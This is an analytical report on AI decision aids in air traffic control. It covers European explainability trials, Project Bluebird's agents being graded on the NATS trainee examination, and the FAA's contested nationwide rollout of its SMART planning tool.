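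Cartocci and colleagues also report that the heat map made participants more willing to use the tool, but Hurter and colleagues had reported that participants found the black box significantly more acceptable. Both teams combined answers to the same two questions: whether participants would like to use the tool in future, and whether they liked its interface. Until someone reconciles the two analyses, neither is good evidence on whether a heat map makes a tool more popular.

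### TAPAS and software that stops working

TAPAS tested explanations for flow planners as well as controllers. For planners, the researchers trained software to spread delays across a day's flights over Spain, then used a decision tree that imitated the software to show why a particular flight had been delayed. Valle, Lema and colleagues report in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* that planners found the explanations appropriate but sometimes obscure, and that the tool showed more than they needed on the job. The planners pointed out that they already trust the Eurocontrol algorithm that allocates delays because it solves the problem, even though they can't see how it works.

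The conflict experiment ran for three days with working controllers from ENAIRE, the Spanish air traffic service, on two sectors above 34,500 feet. The prototype ran alongside the Spanish control system. It looked 10 minutes ahead and listed each conflict in a table with the aircraft involved, the time left, the closest distance and a ranking of possible clearances. The researchers tried three levels of automation. At the highest level, the software carried out its own solutions while the controller monitored it. The researchers collected opinions through questionnaires, discussions and observation. Valle and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part or give any statistics.

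When controllers disagreed with a clearance, they still tended to accept it if it solved the conflict. Most thought more information would not have changed their understanding. They wanted the software to work reliably, and they valued seeing the effect of a solution before deciding on it. In CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, a European Commission article, the project's coordinator, José Manuel Cordero, compared the advice to chess moves. Some moves need no explanation and others need a lot, but beyond a certain point an explanation becomes too complex to be useful.

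TAPAS was also the only one of the three projects to report what happened when the software malfunctioned. The researchers made it fail at the highest level of automation, and in every run the controller noticed and took over the remaining conflicts. This is encouraging, but Valle and colleagues had expected it because the controllers were well trained. The controllers had also not spent years watching software do their work, and they warned that they would lose the skill to take over if they did. The experiment did not compare failures with and without explanations, so the display may not have affected the result. Controllers may also find it easier to notice that a system has stopped working than that it has proposed a turn five degrees too small.

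The European projects mostly studied how controllers responded to sound advice, but American researchers had been studying unreliable aids long before. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, simulated a future in which pilots and controllers would share decisions. They gave experienced controllers a conflict detection aid and examined how its reliability affected their performance and mental workload. Rovira and Parasuraman (2010), in *Transitioning to future air traffic management*, studied how imperfect automation affects controllers' attention as well as their performance. In an experiment of this type, researchers can let an aid work correctly until controllers rely on it, then have it miss a conflict, and compare how many controllers notice with how many find the same conflict unaided.

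| Project | Accepting advice | Liking it | Catching wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAHALO | Recorded whether controllers used or altered each turn, and in Sweden whether they rejected it | Ratings of agreement | Not tested |
| ARTIMATION | Yes-or-no agreement with each solution | Ratings and a final preference | Not tested |
| TAPAS | Observed and discussed, without published counts | Questionnaires and discussions | Tested with malfunctions, but without comparing explanations |

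Every condition in the main MAHALO and ARTIMATION experiments included advice, so the results don't show whether controllers would have done better without it. The design of another SESAR project, JARVIS, could show this. Eight controllers with more than 10 years' experience worked both with conflict detection alone and with advice from an AI trained on real controllers' decisions, according to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*.

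### Whether explanations help

The main argument for explanations is that controllers are responsible for the clearances they give and cannot judge advice without knowing what it is based on. Suppose the software in the earlier example recommends the 20-degree turn and predicts a separation of 7.8 miles. It has used the second aircraft's flight-plan speed of 480 knots, but the aircraft is flying at 420, so the turn will leave the two only 4.7 miles apart. A controller who sees the assumed speed can compare it with the radar and find the mistake.

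The same example shows how an explanation can mislead. If the screen shows only that the turn will give 7.8 miles, the controller has a precise and reassuring reason to accept bad advice. The explanation repeats the software's error because it comes from the same calculation. None of the three projects tested whether explanations make controllers more likely to accept wrong advice, though some ARTIMATION participants feared that people would stop checking such a tool once they trusted it. An explanation is more useful for catching errors if it shows the software's assumptions in a form that the controller can check against other information.

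Controllers may have no time to check explanations. Supporters reply that explanations can stay hidden until a controller asks for them. One controller interviewed by Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, suggested a "Why?" button that would highlight the relevant traffic on the radar. To reduce clutter, TAPAS let controllers hide columns they did not need. The team also moved its table from a second screen onto the radar display so that controllers did not have to look away.

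A button solves only part of the problem, because a controller has to suspect something before pressing it. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which draws on MAHALO and ARTIMATION, recommends transparency for tasks without time pressure and for cases where the controller and the software disagree. In a live conflict these recommendations contradict each other, because a disagreement makes an explanation more valuable but also takes up the time needed to read it. The guidelines also recommend giving advice before the controller has decided what to do. That avoids some disagreements, but it means the controller has no solution of their own to compare with the software's.

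Cocchioni and colleagues also suggest that personalised advice may need less explanation. Controllers would accept it more quickly, but when software has learned to imitate a controller, its agreement with that controller is weak evidence that both are right. If the controller tends to overlook slow aircraft, the software may have learned to do the same, and then neither would catch the other's mistake.

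Fennedy and colleagues first asked whether controllers need explanations at all, which the earlier projects had largely taken for granted. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, who had an average of about eight years' experience. Each interview lasted between two and three and a half hours. The controllers imagined an AI system proposing a solution in a busy sector and considered 11 reasons for wanting an explanation.

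All eight participants wanted an explanation for writing a report afterwards, and seven wanted one for justifying a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one to learn from the software, and six to find out why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. When the advice matched their own view, only one wanted an explanation, and then only on request. When they disagreed with the advice, half wanted one, and the rest were undecided or did not. Five said an explanation was unnecessary when they doubted a new system, and one of them reasoned that people who distrust a system will also distrust its explanations.

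Controllers therefore asked for explanations most consistently for work done after the aircraft are safe. They also tended to rank that work as least important and safety as most important, though the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. Two of them liked the idea of AI writing a report in a way that protected them. An investigator would instead need a record of the information the software and the controller had at the time. The interviews involved only eight people and an imagined conflict, so they are better evidence of what controllers expect to want than of what would help them under pressure.

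Detailed explanations are more promising in training. The TAPAS controllers appreciated them while learning the system and seldom consulted them once they understood its approach. ARTIMATION participants also saw a use for the heat map and storyboard in training, although two warned that trainees who met such tools too early might copy the software before developing their own strategies. Theis and colleagues found in their review that information about a system's limits and possible failures can increase trust and acceptance. Controllers may benefit more from learning some of the situations in which they should and shouldn't trust a tool before it first gives them unexpectedly bad advice.

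### What LOKI added

LOKI, a project at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), involved controllers before the software existed. According to slides by Bruder (2024), the team held a workshop in 2022 to specify what controllers required from an AI colleague. It then designed a "digital interactive reliable controller" and assessed it against those requirements in workshops in 2023 and 2024. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* describes the result as an AI-supported member of the control team.

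The LOKI researchers set out requirements that go well beyond explaining a single piece of advice. Theis and colleagues cite workshops in which experienced pilots and controllers expected difficulties with dividing tasks, working as a team and monitoring a highly automated workplace. They conclude that AI in a control centre should help people keep track of the situation and communicate with each other, especially when safety is at risk.

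The three SESAR experiments left most of this out. TAPAS controllers worked without the planning colleague who would normally support them, and ARTIMATION participants solved one conflict at a time. In MAHALO, the agent rather than the controller handed aircraft over to the next sector. A controller interviewed by Fennedy and colleagues saw "no room for creativity" in live traffic, because an unusual solution makes a controller unpredictable to the rest of the team. Even if an agent convinces one controller that an unexpected turn is a good idea, the controller in the next sector still has to work out why the aircraft is arriving from an unfamiliar direction.

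## AI agents tested on the British trainee controllers' examination

Most of the experiments on explanations started from sound advice. Researchers in Project Bluebird first tested whether an agent could control traffic competently, using the standard that NATS applies to its own trainees.

The project began in 2021 with £3 million of public money for five years, according to *Propelling the application of artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (2021) by CANSO, the trade association of air traffic control providers. NATS's *Project Bluebird* reports a team of more than 40 experts from the three partner organisations.

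### A simulated copy of the airspace

The agents practise and sit their examination in BluebirdDT, a digital twin (a simulation built from a real system's data). Pepper, Keane and colleagues built it from the records of more than 20 million flights (*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, 2026). It covers the 32 sectors of London Area Control. An agent can control one sector while recorded or live traffic plays in the others. When an aircraft enters the agent's sector, the simulator starts generating the aircraft's movements so that it can respond to the agent's clearances.

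The twin reproduces much of the uncertainty that controllers face. An agent receives the forecast wind, but the aircraft fly in a different wind that is hidden from it. Simulated pilots respond after a delay, and researchers can make them misunderstand an instruction. Aircraft of the same type climb and descend at different rates, which the twin generates from patterns in past flights.

The twin can also make a single best prediction for each flight. For Boeing 737-800s descending during one week in July 2019, its predicted rate of descent was wrong by an average of 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard European model. An error of 566 feet per minute lasting two minutes would still use up the 1,000-foot minimum vertical separation.

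### Machine Basic Training

NATS's trainees start with a five-month course that combines classroom teaching with about 30 simulator exercises. In the exercises, they control a fictional sector called Medway, using radar and paper strips, while another person plays the pilots over the radio. Those who pass go on to advanced training but are still a long way from a licence.

The Bluebird team spent a year adapting this course for agents, with help from working controllers and instructors, and called the result Machine Basic Training. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* traces the course's contents to UK Regulation 2015/340, which lists what a trainee must learn. The Civil Aviation Authority sorts these requirements by type of controlling, and NATS records how it teaches and tests each one. Instructors can assess 39 of the objectives, such as identifying separation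 problems, by watching someone control traffic. The agents do not sit the written and oral examinations that test trainees on aviation law and similar subjects.

NATS grades its trainees on six competencies:

- safety
- controlling, which means instructing aircraft effectively
- planning
- coordination, which includes handing over each aircraft at the agreed place and level
- communication with pilots
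- human factors, such as resilience after a mistake

The agents receive grades only for the first four. They send clearances as text in a fixed format, so they never have to speak clearly or catch an error in a readback. The team's detailed list has 64 kinds of behaviour, but the test leaves out 22 of them and covers three only in part. For example, an agent does not have to resolve a conflict by negotiating with the next sector, or handle an aircraft whose transponder has failed. The twin also allows several transmissions at once, whereas a human controller has to fit every instruction onto one radio frequency.

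Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like, but three others stay hidden until the examination. Each lasts 30 minutes. An instructor watches, writes a report and marks each competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then reads the reports together and grades each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark, and the assessor can forgive an isolated mistake but not a pattern of errors. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

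### Hawk and Falcon

The first two candidates, Hawk and Falcon, work in very different ways. Hawk follows a decision tree, a branching set of rules that its developers drew from expert interviews and training materials. One group of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and gets them up to cruising level sooner. Falcon represents each flight's plan as a series of points and levels. It generates variations on these plans and repeatedly adjusts them towards the better ones, searching for a set that is safe and efficient for all the aircraft together.

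Both sat the examination in January 2025, and Hawk sat it again in August.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

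Falcon did well in coordination because its developers had required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. In January, Hawk failed to get three aircraft to their exit levels. One missed by so much that it affected two other sectors, and the assessor noted that Hawk had not tried making it circle to lose height. The developers changed Hawk's rules, and in August every aircraft left at the right level. They also made Hawk look for conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance, which brought its planning up to standard.

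In an interview for CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS attributed one agent's failure to a lack of processing power. The team had reduced how far ahead the agent could plan so that it would run in real time in front of the instructor. That could explain that agent's weak planning, but Hawk improved because its developers rewrote its logic.

Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade. I am more cautious about the improvement, because Hawk seems to have been tested on the same three exercises both times, and its developers read the January reports between the two tests.

 

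That makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to traffic that Hawk's developers had not heard about. The most important competency is the only one still missing.

### Predicted and ensured separation

Both agents failed on safety, though neither let aircraft get too close in any exercise. The assessor's summary for Falcon records no losses of separation but several situations in which "safety was not ensured". Hawk's summary lists six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance, which Hawk apparently gave before the necessary headings.

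A clearance can be unsafe even when nothing goes wrong, as in this invented case. Two aircraft are 56 nautical miles apart and flying towards each other at 480 knots each, so the gap closes by 16 miles a minute. One is level at flight level 280. The other is at 240, and its pilot wants to climb to 320. An agent clears it to climb all the way. At 2,000 feet per minute, it passes flight level 290 after two and a half minutes and is then 1,000 feet above the other aircraft. They are still 16 miles apart, 41 seconds before the gap falls to five miles, so the agent correctly predicted that they would stay separated.

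If the pilot starts climbing 30 seconds late and the aircraft climbs at only 1,700 feet per minute, it will be only about 570 feet above the other aircraft when the gap between them falls to five miles, which is a loss of separation.

A controller could ensure separation by clearing the aircraft only to flight level 270. It would then stay at least 1,000 feet below the other aircraft however late or slow the climb was, and it would level off there even if the radio failed. The controller could clear it to flight level 320 once the two had passed and were five miles apart again, a little under four minutes after the start. The drawback for the airline is just over two minutes of level flight.

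Wind can have a similar effect on sideways separation. Suppose one aircraft is following its route and correcting for the wind, while another flies a fixed heading six miles to the side. An unexpected 15-knot crosswind pushes the second aircraft towards the first by a quarter of a mile each minute, so after four minutes they are down to the five-mile minimum. A heading that took the second aircraft gradually away from the first would have left room for the wind.

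NATS teaches trainees to give clearances that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. Hawk and Falcon had no losses of separation in these exercises, so a test that counted only those would have found no errors. The instructors also considered what would have happened if a pilot had been slower or the wind had changed, and failed both agents on that basis. This is the best argument for having people examine an agent, although engineers could automate part of the job by rerunning each clearance with slower pilots and different winds.

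### Checking the examiners and the simulator

Grades based on judgement are useful only if different instructors would give similar ones. To check this, the Bluebird team replayed 19 runs of about 30 minutes, some by agents and some by human trainees, and at least seven instructors marked each run independently.

Spearman's rho compares the order in which two instructors rank the runs. It is 1 if the orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.59. Kendall's W measures agreement among all the instructors at once, on a scale from 0 to 1, and was 0.64. When the researchers shuffled the marks at random many times, the results were clearly lower, so the agreement was not due to chance. Instructors marked agents about as consistently as they marked trainees.

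These figures show moderate agreement about which runs were better, but are weaker evidence of agreement about which runs should pass. If one instructor gives three runs 4, 3 and 2 and a stricter colleague gives them 3, 2 and 1, they rank the runs identically, but with a pass mark of 3 they disagree about the middle run. The team also calculated a measure that accounts for such differences and reports similar results. Even so, a single instructor marks each examination run, and a different one might have marked it differently, though the separate assessor reduces this risk. Agreement also does not show that the marks predict safe work in a real sector, since all the instructors could overlook the same weakness.

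The team checked the simulator by feeding it clearances that trainees had given on the college's own simulator and comparing where the aircraft went in each. In the three examination exercises, the average error was between 0.17 and 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and between 10 and 37 feet vertically. Instructors had suggested limits of 2.5 miles and 500 feet, beyond which an error might create or remove a conflict. In the worst exercise, the errors for about 8 per cent of aircraft exceeded these limits, and the researchers checked those aircraft by hand.

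The agents therefore faced nearly the same problems as the trainees. But the comparison was with another simulator, so it does not show how an agent would cope with real traffic. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) sets out a broader assurance case for the twin, meaning the evidence and argument that it is accurate enough for its purpose. Pepper and colleagues point out that this case does not cover the safety of using an agent in operations.

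### Later agents

By January 2026, the project had five mature agents. Some use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Such agents tend to issue a stream of tiny corrections that no pilot could follow. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell and De Ath (2026) solved this by combining bursts of small actions into ordinary clearances. Their agent, with only five basic actions, followed routes about as well as one with 37. They also trained agents to manage climbs and descents and to keep two aircraft apart, which is much simpler than a full examination exercise.

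Mallard, the agent in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, comes closer to solving the safety problem that Hawk and Falcon had. Before it commits to a plan, it simulates up to an hour of traffic with different winds and late pilot responses. It also checks what would happen if it lost radio contact for 15 minutes and every aircraft followed its last clearance. If it finds a conflict, it tries standard solutions in ranked order and simulates the whole sector again after each one, because moving one aircraft may put it in the way of another. If none works, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller.

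Mallard would reject the direct climb to flight level 320 if one of its simulations combined a late enough pilot response with a slow enough climb. Stopping the climb at 270 is safe without anyone having to estimate the delay or the climb rate. Mallard's checks also depend on the accuracy of the twin that runs them, and a test in the same twin might not reveal an error in it. Its developers have tried it on a few of the training exercises but not yet on the full examination. They designed it for airspace with fixed, well-spaced routes and would hand control back to people if severe weather made those routes unusable.

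### Live trials and ARGOS

The researchers behind the examination wrote in January 2026 that automating controllers' decisions still seemed distant. Later sources support that view for live operations.

Bluebird had planned to be testing an agent on live data by now. Karp and Iannotta, writing in the magazine *Aerospace America* before Easter 2025, described an earlier trial in which an agent controlled recorded traffic in London Middle while human controllers directed recorded traffic in the sector above. The next step was to be a "shadow" trial in 2026. The agent would receive live data from Swanwick through a one-way link, so it could not affect real flights. It would instruct simulated copies of the aircraft, and researchers would compare its work with that of the controllers on duty. The comparison would become harder as the trial went on, because once the agent turned an aircraft that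 the human had left alone, the two would be dealing with different traffic.

In January 2026 the project still aimed to hold this trial, and no results seem to have been published since. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) describes Bluebird as research into modelling and decision support. In August, Procter wrote in Stuff that NATS was committed to keeping humans in the loop for the foreseeable future. The twin has found a practical use before the agents have, as NATS now uses a version of it to help recruit trainee controllers.

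EUROCONTROL's ARGOS, intended for the Maastricht centre that handles upper airspace over part of north-west Europe, is the closest to an operational system. According to the *ARGOS Factsheet*, it will show controllers which solutions are free of conflict, recommend the best ones and, in some conditions such as night traffic, carry them out itself. It uses hand-written problem-solving rules rather than machine learning. A notice for *Provision of Time-based support for ARGOS PROTO JavaScript Programmer for MUAC* (2026) records a contract signed on 23 July 2026 that can run for up to three years, which suggests that work on the prototype will continue for some time.

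Other research on Maastricht's airspace is also still in simulation. *Solution space path planning* (2026) tested software that finds conflict-free paths through the centre's Delta sector. In the tests, all the aircraft entered at the same moment. If the software found no safe path for an aircraft, it flew straight on and counted as a failure.

Getting an AI agent approved may take longer than developing it. In seven months, Hawk went from failing four competencies to failing one, and its latest grades are already more than a year old. But *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case built around an imagined live trial, notes that Britain has no established route for approving an agent trained by reinforcement learning, even one that only gives advice.

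### Whether an examination for people suits an agent

Ninety minutes of simulated traffic is a small sample, but it is enough for a human trainee, partly because the examiner can assume common sense. Someone who can separate aircraft in Medway will also notice that a pilot sounds confused, or realise that a radar label that has jumped 20 miles must be wrong, so NATS does not need to test every such case. Trainees also have years of further supervision ahead of them. An agent could give the same clearances in the examination without having that common sense.

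Controllers have seen Hawk do things that a competent colleague would not. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to comment aloud as they watched Hawk and Falcon work. Hawk treated one aircraft as a threat to a slower one ahead, although it was catching up at only 12 knots and would need 25 minutes to gain five miles. Hawk also kept another aircraft on an assigned heading when the aircraft could have returned to its own route, and the controllers could not understand why. They often judged that both agents fell short of good controlling, and one described becoming more negative each time an agent failed to act early.

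These errors were inefficient rather than dangerous, and the controllers could spot them because the display marked which aircraft the agent considered relevant. The errors are evidence both for and against the examination. In its favour, an instructor's written report can describe odd behaviour that a score would not show. Developers can also test an agent far more thoroughly than they can test a trainee. The twin runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so an agent could work through 1,000 half-hour exercises in 10 hours.

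More exercises like these would not answer the objection, though, because common sense matters most in situations that the exercises leave out. Researchers still have to set up by hand any radio failures, cabin decompressions or aircraft straying into the airspace. The competencies that the agents skip also include the conversations in which a controller would first hear that something was wrong. The team could use the twin's simulated pilots to add misheard clearances to the examination now. It would also need to test an agent together with the controller meant to supervise it, because Machine Basic Training grades the agent alone.

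## The FAA's AI tool for planning air traffic

American air traffic planners began using an AI tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) in September 2026, while Britain's AI agents were still in simulation. SMART forecasts where too many flights will need the same airspace or runway and recommends changes to schedules and routes, mainly before takeoff. It does not issue clearances. Its work is flow management, which Eurocontrol does in Europe, and people usually have time to correct a mistake in it. The FAA extended SMART from the Washington area to the whole country after 50 days. Two weeks later, members of Congress were still asking for evidence that it had been ready.

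### From a quiet competition to national use

The FAA developed SMART without publicity at first. In April 2026, The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reported that the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, was leading the project personally. Three companies were competing for it: Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence (ASI), a small firm whose software several airlines already used.

ASI won a contract worth $875 million over 12 years for two connected systems. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced the award on 22 June in *MODERN SKIES* (2026). Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) will replace the decades-old software at the FAA's national command centre, which balances traffic against capacity. SMART is an addition to FMDS that uses its data to coordinate schedules and routes before departure.

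Officials described a cautious start. Daleo reported in *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* that the first demonstration would focus on en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above. In mid-September, Ryan (2026) reported in *Duffy* that the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, had promised "a slow roll into the airspace" for AI in general. SMART went into use on 21 September for the airspace around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. Kavi and Demirjian (2026) reported in *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports* that nationwide deployment was expected in 2028.

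On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of the centres that control American en route traffic. Lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any wider use, but 90 days from the launch would not have ended until 20 December. The 2028 date may refer to the full set of functions, since SMART's first job was narrow. *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) described that job as rescheduling flights that bad weather had cancelled.

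The FAA's first results concern efficiency. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel per flight. The total was 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons, from three or four flights a day. Planners reroute flights around bad weather anyway, so some of the saving might have happened without SMART. Data on how often its forecasts were wrong and how many of its recommendations local managers rejected would be better evidence about safety.

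### Scheduling conflicts and lost separation

A scheduling conflict exists when more flights plan to use a runway or sector at a certain time than it can handle. The usual result is a delay. If 45 flights are due to land in one hour at an airport that can take 36 (invented figures), nine will have to wait, and those aircraft may still be at their gates in different cities. A loss of separation, by contrast, occurs when two aircraft in the air come too close to each other.

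Officials use the word "conflict" for both. Bedford said in June that air traffic staff manage "thousands of scheduling conflicts" every day, and that these end up as delays. Duffy was less clear in April, when The Air Current quoted him as saying that a controller would get a notice, change one aircraft's path slightly and "deconflict it an hour and a half or two hours before". That sounds like a controller's ordinary work of keeping aircraft separated, done much earlier.

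No software could reliably predict a loss of separation between two particular airliners that far ahead. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute, so one that takes off two minutes late will be 16 miles from its planned position, more than three times the usual minimum separation. A 1 per cent error in its forecast speed adds up to nearly 10 miles after two hours. NATS's iFACTS forecasts only 18 minutes ahead.

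Crowding is easier to forecast than close encounters between aircraft, because a flight that runs two minutes late barely changes the number of aircraft in a sector that hour. Planners can therefore thin out the traffic to make close encounters rarer, but controllers still have to find and resolve the ones that remain.

### Who decides, and how a bad forecast reaches a controller

SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. Several groups of people then handle its recommendations. The last column of this table gives examples of what each group might know that is missing from the forecast.

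| Who | What they decide | What they might add |
|---|---|---|
| FAA specialists in Washington | What the data mean and which recommendations to forward | How well recent forecasts turned out |
| The FAA's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia | How to manage congestion nationally | Problems in other regions |
| Airlines | Whether they can agree to a new route or departure time | Crew hours and passengers' connections |
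| Managers at each control facility | Whether to carry out a recommendation | Who has just called in sick |
| Controllers | Which clearances will keep aircraft separated | What the traffic is doing now |

A bad forecast can still get past all of them. In a hypothetical example, a sector can take 40 flights an hour, and 50 plan to cross it between 5 and 6 p.m. The sector next to it can also take 40 but expects only 28. SMART recommends sending 10 flights through the second sector, and everyone agrees. The forecast has storms reaching the second sector at 7 p.m., but they arrive at 5 and cut its capacity to 25. By then, 30 of its 38 flights are in the air. The command centre can keep the other eight on the ground, but the 30 already flying are five more than the sector can take.

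If planners had instead delayed the 10 extra flights at their gates, the second sector would have had only its original 28 flights, perhaps 22 of them airborne, and could have handled them. A reroute saves more time than a ground delay when the forecast is right, but it is harder to undo if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

Local managers could split the sector if a second controller were free, or ask neighbouring centres to slow some arrivals. If neither worked in time, one controller would have too many aircraft, all trying to avoid the same storms, and less time to check each crossing. A scheduling mistake would then make a loss of separation more likely.

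If the five people in the table all rely on the same weather forecast, they are not independent checks. The local manager is probably best placed to notice a mistake, but sees only part of the national picture and may assume the specialists in Washington know better. In a letter dated 9 October, Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) and more than two dozen other lawmakers asked how much weight staff should give SMART's recommendations. They also asked whether staff could override a recommendation after local management had accepted it, and whether the FAA records such decisions. Without that record, the FAA could not tell whether managers were weighing the recommendations or accepting them all.

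### The FAA's case and the airlines' support

The case for SMART starts with problems in how air traffic is planned without it. The Department of Transportation says information on weather, airport capacity and other factors is spread across separate systems, so staff often have to use numerous screens and spreadsheets. Airlines and the FAA also plan from different data on different timetables. As a result, according to the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, problems may not show up until aircraft are at the gate, taxiing or in the air. Bedford has called the system "woefully unorganized" and said that no FAA facility can see the entire national airspace in one picture.

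Earlier warning gives planners less disruptive options. If they learn of an overload in the morning, they could move a few departures by 10 minutes, whereas if they discover it in late afternoon, they might have to hold aircraft in the air. If the forecasts are good, controllers will face fewer overloaded sectors, so SMART could make their work safer without taking over any of it. Duffy has played down the technology, calling it essentially "dumb AI" that gives controllers additional tools while they remain in charge.

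Airlines for America, the big carriers' trade association, welcomed the contract in June. Its chief executive, Chris Sununu, said people had talked about such a programme for decades. The industry seems to have been less comfortable with the launch date. The October letter cites a Politico report headlined "Inside airlines' panic as FAA pushed new AI tool", in which airline officials said SMART was not yet "ready to immediately transform flight operations". An airline can support the idea but object to the timetable, especially if its dispatchers have to adjust to the new routes.

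### How Alaska Airlines' dispatchers came to accept the software

Alaska Airlines has used software from the same company since 2021. The program, Flyways AI, forecasts traffic, wind and weather and suggests more efficient routes to the dispatchers who plan the airline's flights from an office near Seattle. In *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026), Bret Peyton, who manages the airline's network operations, says the dispatchers were sceptical at first. Managers had to persuade them that the program was a decision aid and would not "run rogue and make weird decisions". Peyton says they accepted it fairly quickly once they saw results.

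Several things made that easier. ASI built Flyways from scratch with Alaska, and dispatchers could look at the options, try out other ideas and choose. When the flight landed a few hours later, they could see how much time and fuel the route had used. These are good conditions for learning when to rely on a tool, and are similar to those of British controllers who see within minutes whether a warning was real. The account comes from managers, though, and dispatchers might tell it differently.

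Alaska credits Flyways with cutting its fuel use by about a million gallons a year and its flying time by tens of thousands of hours. These figures are hard to reconcile, because at the rate in the FAA's results (80 gallons for every 10 minutes), a million gallons corresponds to about 2,100 hours. The hours may be a total since 2021. The fuel saving averages less than two gallons a flight across the airline's roughly 1,500 flights a day, but it could still be large on the few flights that Flyways reroutes.

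The experience applies only partly to a national system. A dispatcher who shortens a route helps their own airline, but a facility manager who accepts a SMART recommendation may take on extra traffic to relieve a sector three states away and may never see the benefit. When planners prevent an overload, nobody can observe whether it would have happened, so the kind of evidence that persuaded the dispatchers will be harder to find.

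Planning for the whole country is also a different problem from planning for one airline. When one airline sends 10 flights through a quiet sector, the sector usually stays quiet, but it fills up if every airline's software chooses it. A national planner has to predict how everyone will respond to its recommendations, and it must decide whose flights wait when there isn't room for all of them. Flyways didn't face that decision because it never had to choose between Alaska and its competitors.

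### The timetable, training and staff shortages

The lawmakers objected mainly to how the FAA introduced SMART. They had seen no safety evaluation or test reports and knew of no effort to train staff. Several sources had told them that frontline safety workers heard about the launch only days beforehand, or not at all. In their letter, they asked whether an official formally approved SMART for operational use, whether anyone signed a safety risk document, and whether the FAA skipped any review steps to meet the September date.

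One of their questions concerns a White House budget office memorandum that classes AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact. Agencies must test such AI before using it, get an independent review of its likely effects and train its operators. SMART's recommendations help determine how many aircraft a controller has to handle, which is a major factor in a sector's safety, though the FAA could argue that a planning tool doesn't control traffic.

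Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, had already raised doubts. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported on 2 October that what Beyer called "a good conversation" with Bedford had eased some of his worries. A week later, Beyer still helped lead the call for a pause, according to Representative Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause* (2026). The two positions are compatible, because Bedford could explain in conversation that SMART only advises, but the lawmakers asked in their letter for test results and records.

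The FAA's announcement of the national expansion did not address the questions about testing and training. 24 House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had "yet to receive any substantive information" showing that the FAA had properly validated the system. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they also raised concerns about possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout. If staff fear punishment for raising doubts, the FAA will lose the people most likely to spot a poor recommendation. The group had asked in October for an audit and now wanted answers by 30 November.

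Other critics object to the FAA's priorities. They argue in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) that SMART won't solve the bigger problems in air traffic control. One of those problems is old equipment. In April, Senator Kaine (2026) and other members of Congress wrote to Bedford about incidents reportedly caused by equipment failures at Potomac TRACON, which handles traffic near the Washington airports. The FAA can answer that it is also replacing radar, software and telecommunications at more than 4,600 sites, with an initial $12.5 billion. SMART's contract averages about $73 million a year, so cancelling it would pay for little of that work.

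Staff time is harder to spare, because the October letter describes a shortage of controllers and an overworked safety workforce. Traffic forecasting software does not add controllers, but SMART might still help by keeping flights within what a short-staffed centre can handle, since staffing is one of its inputs. However, the Department of Transportation also wants it to increase airspace capacity, which could use up the margin that absorbs forecasting errors. For example, a sector that can take 40 flights an hour has room for six unexpected arrivals if planners schedule 34, but only one if better forecasts lead them to schedule 39.

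The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the American controllers' union, stresses that humans will continue to separate aircraft, and the FAA makes the same commitment in its fact sheet. This commitment addresses the fear that software will replace controllers, but it also means that controllers will have to handle whatever traffic results from the plan.

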